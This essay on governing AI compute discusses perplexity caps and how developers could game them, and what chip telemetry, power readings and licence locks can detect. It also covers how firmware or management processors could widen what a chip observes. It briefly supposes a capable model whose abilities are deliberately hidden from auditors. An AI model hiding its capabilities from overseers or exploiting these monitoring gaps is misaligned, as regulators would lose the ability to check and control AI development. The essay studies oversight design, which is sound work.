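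Some observers think the extra access would give a better measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Even so, a single number would probably not satisfy the people enforcing the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that developers could game it. It gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice that, but to catch subtler distortions they might have to read the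 company's training algorithms and datasets, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A limit expressed as one number would then lead to inspection of nearly everything that an aggregate meter does not observe.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss after pretraining does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would leave that stage unrestricted. In Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own difficulties in making models behave as intended. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

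Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores for open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies' models, a cap could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold, especially once a cap had pushed companies to focus on the later stages of training.

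Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to pair a perplexity limit with restrictions on progress in training methods. Otherwise companies could keep discovering improvements and apply them all as soon as somebody relaxed or broke the limit. Enforcing these restrictions would mean supervising research itself, including small experiments that add little to a data centre's compute total.

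## What aggregate readings reveal and which rules they can enforce

A meter can enforce a rule only if its readings differ between what the rule allows and what it forbids. Those differences also reveal information, so a reading that can enforce more rules usually reveals more. Aggregate readings range from a single bit to a detailed statistical summary, so knowing that a reading is aggregate tells us little about how much it reveals or which rules it can enforce.

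### A test for enforceable rules

Let x be a complete description of a situation, including the program, the data and the customer. The sensor turns x into a reading s = f(x), such as an operation total. A rule R(x) assigns every situation either "allow" or "block". The device never receives x, so it has to decide from s alone.

- The device can enforce R without error if, and only if, R(x) = R(y) for every two situations x and y with f(x) = f(y).

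To see why, suppose two situations produce the same reading but the rule allows one and blocks the other. The device has to treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong. If no such pair exists, every reading has exactly one correct answer, and the device can look it up in a table.

The drug company's and the military contractor's jobs in the earlier example have equal operation totals, so a device that reads only totals can only allow both or block both. It can enforce a cap of 10^21 operations per chip per quarter, because the cap depends only on the total, but it cannot enforce a ban on military customers or on training with protein sequences.

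Guessing does not help. If the device blocks jobs with this total with probability q, it wrongly blocks the permitted job with probability q and wrongly allows the forbidden one with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

An official who also has a rental list showing who used the chips on which days can combine it with the totals and tell the two jobs apart. The official can then enforce a customer rule without any change to the device.

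The test also shows why very short reports keep a device's own powers narrow. A device that receives only a yes or no about one fixed limit has four possible policies: block everything above the limit, block everything below it, block everything, or allow everything. Longer reports support more rules. Rounding or summarising a reading can only merge situations that the original reading distinguished, so it never adds a rule and may remove some.

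Enforcement without error is a strict standard, and regulators may accept a device that is right most of the time. Whether a device can be that accurate depends on how much its readings for permitted and forbidden work overlap, and measuring the overlap takes experiments.

### How many bits a report can carry

One way to compare reports is to count the bits they contain. The table assumes 16 bits for each repeated measurement.

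| Report | Most bits per day |
|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 |
| One stored total | 64 |
| Electricity reading every 15 minutes | 1,536 |
| Nine chip counters, each read once a second | 12.4 million |
| Power reading ten times a second | 13.8 million |

The last figure is 16 bits × 10 readings per second × 86,400 seconds. These readings measure only electrical power, but they can hold over 200,000 times as much information as a stored total.

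These figures are upper limits. A chip that repeats the same calculation all day produces repetitive readings, which carry much less information than their length suggests. But reports from many chips add up. If each of the 29,300 chips in the earlier training run sent one yes-or-no answer a day, the regulator would receive 29,300 bits each day, and the pattern of answers could show which chips were busy on the same days.

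### Naming a customer from a reading

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives the minimum information that an observer needs to identify something with a given error rate. Suppose a data centre has M equally likely customers, and the observer wants to name the right one with an error rate of at most e. The reading must then contain at least this many bits of information about the customer:

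- log₂ M − h(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)
- where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For 1,000 customers and a 10% error rate, this comes to 9.97 − 0.47 − 1.00, or about 8.5 bits. A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which raises the observer's chance of naming the right customer from 1 in 1,000 to at most 2 in 1,000. Nine daily answers could carry enough information, but they would help only if they depended on who the customer was.

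A 64-bit total is long enough to distinguish the 1,000 customers, but if they all run identical jobs, it contains no information about which customer it came from. Fano's inequality can therefore show only that a report is too short to identify someone, not that a longer one will succeed.

Outside knowledge reduces the information an observer needs to identify the customer. If contracts show that only eight customers rent enough chips to produce the reading, the observer needs about 2.3 bits. With two candidates, the minimum is about 0.5 bits, which a single yes-or-no answer could supply. If one customer accounts for 90% of all jobs, the observer can name that customer every time and reach a 10% error rate without any reading.

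Invoices make it especially easy to identify a client from an aggregate reading. If the data centre's bills list how many operations each client bought in a quarter, a precise total that matches only one bill identifies the client almost as well as a name would.

### What telemetry reveals about a job

Researchers have measured how much they can infer from telemetry that contains no weights, training data or text. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was meant to help computing centres match jobs to suitable hardware. The team ran 3,430 jobs on a cluster at MIT, using 26 kinds of neural network for images, language and graphs. Seven sensors on each chip recorded its utilisation, memory use, temperatures and power draw.

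The team took a minute of readings from each recording and reduced its 3,780 values to 28, which described how much each sensor varied and how each pair of sensors moved together. A random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on an answer, then tried to identify the network from those 28 values. It was right 93% of the time for readings from the middle of a job and 82% for the first minute, when many jobs are still loading data. With a more conventional compression of the full record, its accuracy on the middle readings was 90%.

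Those 28 numbers are aggregates in the ordinary sense of the word, and they were enough to identify the network. They could also hint at a customer's business. Two of the networks, SchNet and DimeNet, predict the properties of molecules, so recognising either would suggest that the customer does chemistry. But these two accounted for only 72 of the jobs, and the overall accuracy does not show how well the program recognised them. The program also chose from a list of 26 networks it had already encountered, which is much easier than identifying an unfamiliar workload in a commercial data centre.

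Work in 2026 has concentrated on whether a chip is training a model or running one for users (inference), a question closer to AI regulation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. The counters included power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, much like the data Nvidia's telemetry service collects for data-centre operators. Across 1,404 runs, a random forest separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked nearly as well as thirty.

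Training leaves such a clear trace partly because it takes more computation than using the model. To produce an answer, a model makes one forward pass through its network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

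*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* had left open whether performance counters could classify workloads without access to a customer's memory. Rahman and Tajdari's result suggests that basic counters can recognise undisguised training, though detection was less reliable against some disguises. The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples that contained no training. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips that only served users would produce about 88,000 false flags a day. A regulator could not investigate each one, so it would have to look for patterns over longer periods.

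Rahman and Tajdari call their signals "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving, which is accurate in that the sensors never read a model or its data. But an observer may still be able to work out which model is running, since the MIT team identified particular networks from very similar readings.

An outsider can also measure a chip's electricity supply without using the chip's own counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. It relied on the rhythm of the current, especially a quieter phase when training updates the weights,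 and not on how much current the chip drew overall.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also found meaningful patterns of chip use in timing and memory delays, without relying on the manufacturer's counters.

These results extend what a device could enforce. An operation counter can't enforce a ban on training, because training and inference can produce equal totals. A detailed power record nearly can, because training and inference seldom look alike in it. None of these studies tried to identify customers or what their data was about, and two customers running the same program would probably still be very hard to tell apart.

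### Checking work against a list of permitted patterns

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used one H200 to test software that learns only from permitted work, whereas most classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current the chip draws while doing it. The software learns these patterns and flags anything that differs.

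The declared work consisted of reading users' prompts, generating text and idling. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. On a separate test day it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, these results come from a single chip running a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

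Under this approach, whoever chooses the recordings of permitted patterns in effect sets the scope of the rule. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the software flagged every sample of it, although the probe had not changed and prompt reading is a routine part of serving a chatbot. With the same equipment, a regulator could approve only certain kinds of AI work and treat everything else as suspicious, at least where the power patterns differ enough.

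### What electricity meters reveal about a household

Household electricity meters raised the same issue earlier. An old meter gave the utility one total a month, while a smart meter can send thousands of readings. Appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, so a detailed record can suggest which ones a household owns and when people use them.

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered smart-meter records in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The public utility in Naperville, Illinois, took readings every 15 minutes, kept them for up to three years, and did not let residents opt out. A citizens' group alleged that the readings showed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. Because the lower court had refused to let the case go ahead, the appeals court assumed these allegations were true without testing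 them.

The court ruled that collecting the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It relied on a 2001 case in which police pointed a thermal camera at a house and inferred that someone was growing cannabis under hot lamps. The camera showed only heat, but the Supreme Court still treated its use as a search. The appeals judges thought years of meter readings could support the same inference with more confidence.

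The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable. The utility collected the data to run the grid, its staff were not police officers, and city rules barred it from giving customer data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that their conclusion could change if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. The frequency of readings limits what the meter records, while police access depends on a policy about who may use the records.

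The policy failed in Sacramento, where the local utility and the police spent more than a decade searching customers' meter data for signs of cannabis growing, according to EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. Slashdot's *Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program in Sacramento* (2025) repeats the group's figures of 650,000 customers and more than 33,000 tips to police. In November 2025 a judge found that the programme broke a state privacy law, and in January 2026 the Sacramento County Superior Court (2026) entered a judgment granting part of the petition and denying the rest.

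The utility looked for customers with high monthly consumption as well as unusual hourly patterns. A monthly total is about the coarsest reading a meter can give, but it still helped select households for the police. It could not distinguish cannabis lamps from other heavy electricity use, so by the enforceability test, using it was bound to produce mistakes. The authorities used it anyway, because a tip only has to justify a closer look. The same could happen with AI chips if officials used high operation totals to decide which customers to investigate.

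### Longer intervals and rounding

Regulators can make readings less revealing, but each method makes compliance harder to check. The simplest method is to report less often. A quarterly total hides the pattern over time that distinguishes training from inference, but it also delays detection. Kimpson's software usually detected training within seconds, whereas a quarterly total might arrive after a forbidden run had finished.

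Modestly reducing the detail of readings may protect very little. When Gargiulo and Kulp repeated their analysis with 1/256 as many readings, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. That still left about 38,000 readings a second, but Rahman and Tajdari succeeded with one reading a second. Neither study tested readings 15 minutes apart, so it is unclear how far apart readings must be before training and inference look the same.

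Rounding loses little accuracy when the rule concerns a large total. A chip like the one in the earlier example could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. If it rounded its quarterly total to the nearest 10^20, it could report only about 78 different values, so each report would carry at most about 6.3 bits of information. Rounding would change each chip's figure by at most 5 × 10^19 operations, so the errors across 29,300 chips could add up to at most 1.5 × 10^24, or 1.5% of a 10^26 threshold. In practice most of the errors would cancel out. Rounding would also make it harder to match a total with a particular invoice, since more customers would share the same figure.

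A report that gives only a yes or no reveals even less, but it is enough to enforce one fixed limit. If the regulator later changes the limit, it usually cannot tell from the old answers who would have broken the new one, which is an advantage for anyone worried about scope expansion.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to a result. It requires that any result be almost as likely whichever version of one participant's data went into the calculation. If D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in that participant's entry, then for every set of possible results S:

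- P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy and requires more noise. Suppose a government wants to publish the total computation of all AI companies in a country, and no company can contribute more than 10^24 operations. With ε = 1, a standard method would add noise with an average size of 10^24. If the national total were 10^27, the typical error would be 0.1%, which is acceptable for a statistic.

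Differential privacy works badly for checking whether one company broke a rule, because the check needs a result that depends strongly on that company's conduct, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. The inequality shows how limited such a check would be if D′ represents a company that obeys the rule and D represents the same company breaking it. At ε = 1, an alarm that goes off for 1% of obedient companies can catch at most 2.7% of those that break the rule. Catching 95% at the same false-alarm rate would require an ε of at least 4.6, which means that an alarm could be 95 times as likely for a company that broke the rule.

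Repeated queries also weaken the protection that noise provides. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, point out that an analyst who can repeat a query with fresh noise can average the answers and get close to the true value. A hundred repetitions would cut the typical error to about a tenth. Reusing the same noise would not help if someone could run the calculation with and without a target's data, because subtracting one result from the other would cancel the noise. The Google researchers therefore want the system to prove how many times anyone can run an analysis. Daily noisy readings from a chip with a steady workload would need a similar limit.

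### Information barriers

Arms-control experts faced a related problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector may need to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it could also reveal design secrets. An information barrier between the detector and the inspector compares the full measurement with agreed criteria, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, and shows only a red or green light. Britain and Norway built prototypes in a joint project that began in 2007.

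The barrier protects the secret but makes errors harder to diagnose. A red light could mean a fake warhead or a faulty detector, and the inspector cannot examine the measurement to find out which. Both sides also have to trust the device. The host country worries that it might leak information, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices, choose one at random for the inspection and let the inspectors take others apart.

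The FlexHEG guarantee processor, which reads almost everything but could release only a certificate, is an information barrier for computation. Petrie and Aarne's proposal to scan randomly chosen chips resembles the remedy used for warhead detectors.

An information barrier can enforce any rule that can be checked using its detector's full measurement, even if it shows the inspector very little. In a warhead inspection, the two sides agree on the criteria before the visit, but a signed update could change the criteria for a guarantee processor's green light.

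## Licences that let a limited meter serve other rules

A licence lock stops a chip when its authorisation lapses, so whoever issues the authorisations can enforce a new rule without building it into the device. They can refuse renewal for reasons unrelated to anything the chip measured. The authorities can therefore have a great deal of leverage even if the meter observes almost nothing.

### How a licence lock works

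Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, and a second group that included Onni Aarne, proposed "offline licensing" for AI chips in January 2024. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. The aim was to make stolen and smuggled chips useless.

Each chip has an identity number that its owner can read but cannot easily change. The owner sends this number to a regulator, which returns a small file signed with a secret key. The file contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can email the request and load the file by hand.

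The chip then takes these steps:

1. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
2. It checks that the file is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. This stops the owner from copying one licence to many chips or using it twice.
3. It stores the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
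4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days. Cycles pass at about the same rate whatever the chip is computing, so the meter is effectively a timer and records even less than an operation counter. Petrie expected the lock to be simpler to build than the limits Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

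When a licence expires, Petrie's chip stops, while the RAND version falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit some basic, safe uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives an existing commercial example of a similar lock, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

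### From firmware to embedded off-switches

Firmware gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes avoiding this weakness by scattering security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

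A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner. The issuer returns a licence that works only for that number, and the block checks it against a public key built into the circuit. The block then reduces the allowance by one unit for each operation and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

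This version gives the issuer more control. Under the 2024 design, an owner could save up licences and keep using the chip after the issuer refused to grant more, although Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof of use before issuing new ones. With embedded blocks, an owner cannot collect licences for random numbers that the chip has not yet generated, and a power cut erases any remaining allowance. The paper recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not immediately stop a data centre.

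Both designs are dead-man's switches, which act when a signal fails to arrive. Smuggling makes this necessary, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. But it also lets an issuer punish an owner simply by withholding the signal.

### Conditions that the chip cannot check

The chip can verify that the issuer signed a licence, but not the issuer's reason for signing it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents, describes the signing key as "the locus of governance authority" and relies on people, not the hardware, to judge harm. The chip in that scheme also enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed. This limits how much the issuer can permit, but nothing in the chip requires the issuer to permit anything.

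Proposals for licence locks often treat this freedom as an advantage. Petrie's 2024 design lets the regulator ask applicants about their identity, location and "usage purpose". Petrie and colleagues list operating licences among "discretionary enforcement mechanisms", which can respond to conduct that the device cannot observe. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners should get new licences only after auditors receive evidence that the chips' use met agreed guarantees. The guarantees could concern total compute, but the same procedure would work if auditors wanted to read the training data.

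Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button" includes both customer checks and chip licensing as ways to prevent violations in advance. An authority that runs both could easily make one depend on the result of the other.

### A provider with 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 AI chips on monthly licences. Each chip reports only its total operations. The authority introduced the lock to enforce a limit on those totals and to disable stolen chips. At the speeds assumed in the earlier training example, each chip would report about 10^21 operations a month, and the whole fleet would report about 10^25.

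The provider has 40 tenants. One rents 300 chips and belongs to a group that the authority now wants to exclude from AI computing, although no law forbids the provider from serving that tenant. A week before the licences expire, the authority asks for a list of all tenants and says it will not renew them until it has approved the list.

If the provider charges $2 per chip per hour, it would lose about $14.4 million in rent during a month without licences, while the unwanted tenant brings in about $432,000 a month. The provider sends the list and drops the tenant. Other customers soon rent the 300 chips and run similar jobs, so the next month's totals look like the previous month's.

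The authority has enforced a customer rule without the meter recording anything new. By the enforceability test, the device could not have applied this rule by itself, because its readings are the same with and without the tenant. The missing information came from the list, which the provider had a reason to hand over because of the lock.

The lock cannot verify that the list is accurate. A provider might leave a name out or accept a front company, just as it might under an ordinary reporting law. The authority could respond by adding conditions, such as requiring copies of invoices, bank records or audit visits. Each would widen the rules without any change to the chip.

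A government could have made the same demand under threat of a fine, and the lock adds little where the government already has broad powers over the provider and uses them quickly. It adds more against a foreign provider, which may be beyond the reach of the authority's courts but still needs its signature every month. The lock also puts the burden of delay on the provider, whose chips stop unless it gets a decision in time. To collect a fine, the authority would have to start a case and win it.

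### Why the sanction is blunt

Refusing a licence stops the whole chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* calls a full-chip kill switch the bluntest way to control a running chip, because it disrupts every other workload on the same system. In the example, refusing all the licences would cut off 39 tenants to which the authority has no objection, perhaps including a hospital.

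Each licence names a chip, so the authority could try to withhold only 300 licences. But the totals do not show which chips the unwanted tenant uses, and the provider could move the tenant's work to other chips. To sanction only that tenant, the authority would need the provider's rental records and some assurance that they stayed accurate.

A government may hesitate to shut down a large data centre over one customer, which restrains its use of licences to some extent. A provider that expects this might refuse the government's demand. A fallback to 1% of performance would hardly help the other customers, because the 10,000 chips would have the capacity of 100. A generous baseline ruleset would protect those customers better, if their work counted as safe.

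*Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights or approved workloads. This would make the sanction much more precise than a lock that observes little can manage, but the blocks would need some way to recognise the weights or workload, and the lock could then enforce content rules directly.

### Safeguards against new conditions

Several changes could make it harder to attach new conditions to a licence. The table compares how each would affect the demand for a tenant list and the lock's original purpose, which was to disable smuggled chips.

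| Safeguard | Could the authority still use the lock to demand the list? | Would the lock still stop smuggled chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Meter with no lock | No | No |
| Automatic renewal based only on the total | No, while the automation stays in place | No |
| Unlinkable licences, anonymous requests | Only by refusing everyone | No |
| Unlinkable licences, identified requests | Yes | Partly |
| Several issuers, any one can renew | Only if all of them refuse | Only if none of them would help the smuggler |
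| Several issuers, most must sign | Yes, and a minority may be enough | Yes |
| Legal limits on conditions | Not lawfully | Yes |

If a chip has a meter but no licensing lock, an authority that dislikes a reading has to use ordinary legal powers. However, a smuggled chip would keep running, and owners could still be pressured in other ways. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that owners who refuse the licensing firmware might lose their warranty or easy approval for future purchases. Suppliers can apply similar pressure. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia makes its monitoring tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers.

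A program could renew licences automatically whenever the reported total is below the limit. The lock could then enforce only rules about totals. But if the program runs on the authority's server, the authority can rewrite it or switch it off, so the protection depends on the authority's policy. If it runs on the chip, nobody outside can withhold a licence, and a smuggler who stays under the limit can use the chip indefinitely. Adding the chip's location or registered owner to the program would restore the export control, but renewal would then depend on more than the reported total.

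**Unlinkable licences.** A blind signature, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, allows someone to sign a message without reading it. In the version based on RSA, a common signature system, the issuer has a public key (n, e) and a secret key d. The chip prepares a licence m, encoded as a number, and picks a random number r:

- The chip sends m × r^e mod n, which hides m.
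- The issuer raises this to the power d and returns m^d × r mod n.
- The chip divides by r and keeps m^d mod n, a valid signature on m.

The issuer cannot later match the licence to the request. It also cannot read the allowance, so it would need a separate key for each allowance size to stop owners from writing in a larger allowance.

Blind signing prevents the authority from seeing which licence it signs, but the authority may still know who is asking. If a provider has to log in to request licences, the authority can demand its tenant list when it does. The authority could issue the provider one blind licence for each registered chip. A thief would then get none, but a dishonest buyer could pass its licences on to chips it had resold. If requests are anonymous and prove only that they come from a genuine chip, the authority can't single out a provider, but it also can't refuse a smuggler.

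Even anonymous licensing might not stay anonymous, because the licence issuer could refuse to answer any chip that does not identify itself. Petrie and colleagues note that an authority could do this in a related scheme, where chips send anonymous signals to prove their location.

Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence. This protects against a stolen key, but it makes it easier to withhold a licence. If k of n issuers must sign, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop a chip. With nine issuers and a two-thirds rule, six must sign and four can block. If all nine must sign, any one of them can demand the tenant list as a condition of signing. If one signature is enough, the chip stops only if all nine refuse.

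A low threshold therefore protects owners best, and Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one of a set of governments could grant. For export controls, though, the set would have to be limited to governments that would refuse the same buyers, and those governments may well also agree on which tenants are unwanted. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control over training runs, and that it is unclear how to choose the signatories or what to do when one does not respond.

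**Legal limits on conditions.** A statute could list the only permitted grounds for refusing to renew a licence, such as a total above the limit or evidence that someone has diverted the chips, and require the issuer to renew in every other case. This is the only safeguard in the table that would both forbid the demand and fully preserve the export control. But a legislature can add grounds later, and a foreign provider may have no right to sue.

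A lawsuit could easily outlast a monthly licence, so the statute could require renewals to continue until a court decides. Smugglers would gain little from this rule, since they would have to come forward and account for their chips. Longer licences would also reduce the pressure on owners, but a stolen chip with a one-year licence could run for up to a year.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

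Nvidia objects to the lock itself, even if a government carefully limits its use. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. China's internet regulator had just asked the company whether its H20 chips could report their location or be shut down remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

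Reber argued that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as in AI data centres, so an attack could do wide damage. Reber cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Reber also rejected comparisons with remote wiping on smartphones, which the user controls, and likened a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

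The security argument applies less well to a licence lock than to a switch that can be triggered remotely. A thief who stole the signing key could unlock chips but couldn't turn them off, because the lock has no "off" command. *Embedded Off-Switches* acknowledges that an attacker could still stop the chips permanently by destroying every copy of the keys, and it recommends keeping backups in different places. It also warns that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate work.

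In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill reply that a backdoor is hidden, whereas their location check would be public and under the owner's control. But the check they defend cannot disable anything, and they agree with Nvidia in opposing kill switches. They say the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause they quote only bars anyone from interpreting the bill "as requiring" one. A later law could still require one, and the bill's own planned assessment would consider features such as throttling.

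Petrie argues that an actual lock could be a fair exchange. Companies might be allowed to sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and owners would probably rather deal with occasional licence requests than give a regulator remote access to their machines. Petrie also wants independent auditors to review the design, and thinks someone other than the chip manufacturer should decide who gets a licence.

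Disclosing the lock resolves the complaint about secrecy and lets buyers take the lock into account. The parking-brake objection, which concerns who may disable the chips and on what grounds, is harder to resolve. A provider that accepted a lock to prevent theft has not agreed to submit its tenant list, and if the list is later required, the chips are already in its data centre and it is too late to turn down the deal.

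## Changing what a deployed chip can observe

An authority that controls a licence lock can widen its rules without changing the device. But making the device read models or training data requires changing the equipment, and the effort this takes varies enormously between designs.

### From a changed setting to a new chip

The smallest change is to switch a setting, such as the confidential mode on Nvidia's recent AI chips, which shields a customer's work from whoever runs the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined this mode on an H100. With the mode off, the server's administrators can freely read the chip's memory and its control registers, the small stores that hold its settings. When the mode is on, a firewall blocks access to the memory and hides nearly all the registers. Of about 4.2 million register addresses probed, only 1,042 still returned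 a value other than zero or an error code. A change of mode takes effect when the chip next resets. If a regulator's monitoring software ran on the server and was meant to read only totals, this setting might be all that kept it from reading the model. Customers can use attestation to check the chip's state before sending it work, so they could notice the change.

Chips with secure boot, a check at start-up, run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so installing new firmware requires the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around an AI chip, so a regulator refused by the chip's designer might turn to another supplier.

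Another option is to add a module with a monitoring processor, which could plug into a storage drive slot. Each tray of chips in Nvidia's NVL72 system has eight of these slots, some of which may be free, and Nvidia lets other companies' devices read the chip's memory directly. Confidential mode currently blocks this kind of access, so Nvidia might have to modify that mode first.

The last resort is new silicon. The table ranks four designs by the effort needed to make them read content, from least to most.

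| Design | Change needed | Who has to take part | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG device | A new rule for a processor that already reads the work | The update authority, and owners who install the update | Minutes to months after the signers agree |
| Firmware meter on a processor with memory access | New signed firmware | The component's manufacturer, and owners who install it | Perhaps months for a simple change |
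| Retrofitted processor that measures only power or traffic volume | A new module or connection in each server | The module's maker, data-centre operators and often the chip's manufacturer | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Fixed counter | A new chip | Chip designers, factories and buyers | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |

Petrie and Aarne give the two longest estimates, both for introducing a complete FlexHEG system. Extending an existing device should take less time, though the figure for firmware meters is only a rough guess. A retrofitted processor's place in the ranking also depends on what it is connected to. A replacement network card that can read the chip's memory belongs with the firmware meters, because expanding what it reads would require only new code.

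### Management processors beside a narrow meter

The ranking assumes that the authority wants to extend the meter. It could instead leave the meter unchanged and use another processor on the same chip.

On Nvidia's chips, the obvious candidate is the management system mentioned earlier, the GPU System Processor, which starts the chip and manages its resources. It can access the memory controllers, according to RISC-V International, which oversees the open instruction set the processor uses. Its firmware comes with Nvidia's ordinary driver software, and a separate security processor checks Nvidia's signature before the firmware can run.

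Nvidia has already expanded this processor's role through software releases. An early edition of *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's driver manual, said that only "a few select products" used the processor by default and that later drivers would extend this to more products. By a later edition, Nvidia was using the firmware by default on every chip that supported it. Nvidia did this to improve performance, not for surveillance, but it shows how routinely a manufacturer can assign new tasks to a processor that customers already own.

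Even in confidential mode, this processor handles protected data. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers through it during the life of one virtual machine, an isolated computer running in software. In 453 of them, the processor read data from the chip's memory, encrypted it and passed it to the customer's virtual machine. The server's owner could not read the contents. Nothing in the study suggests that Nvidia uses this access to inspect anyone's work, but because the processor can read the memory, customers have to rely on its firmware to prevent that.

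Attestation offers some protection. The chip signs hashes of its firmware, and the customer's software compares them with reference values published by Nvidia. This would expose firmware that Nvidia had not approved, but it would not show what an approved version reads, because most of the code is closed. Petrie and colleagues recommend encouraging companies to publish the designs of modules such as this one, which would make an unwelcome update easier to spot.

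Limiting what a meter can observe therefore doesn't limit what the rest of the chip can observe. An inspector might examine the wiring of an operation counter and correctly conclude that the counter can't read the model, even though a processor elsewhere on the chip can. An authority that wanted to use that processor would need the manufacturer to sign code for it. That is a real obstacle, but it depends on one company's willingness to refuse, and governments have already gone to court to make a phone maker rewrite its software.

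### Conflicting goals inside FlexHEG

FlexHEG's privacy depends almost entirely on its code and on the people who can change it. Petrie and Aarne's list of 25 design goals includes access to the chip's workload data, the ability to control the chip's use and a secure way to update the rules. It also includes the absence of backdoors for surveillance or control. These goals are compatible if "backdoor" means only a secret one. On that reading, an update that openly required the processor to report on training data would violate none of them if the right parties had signed it.

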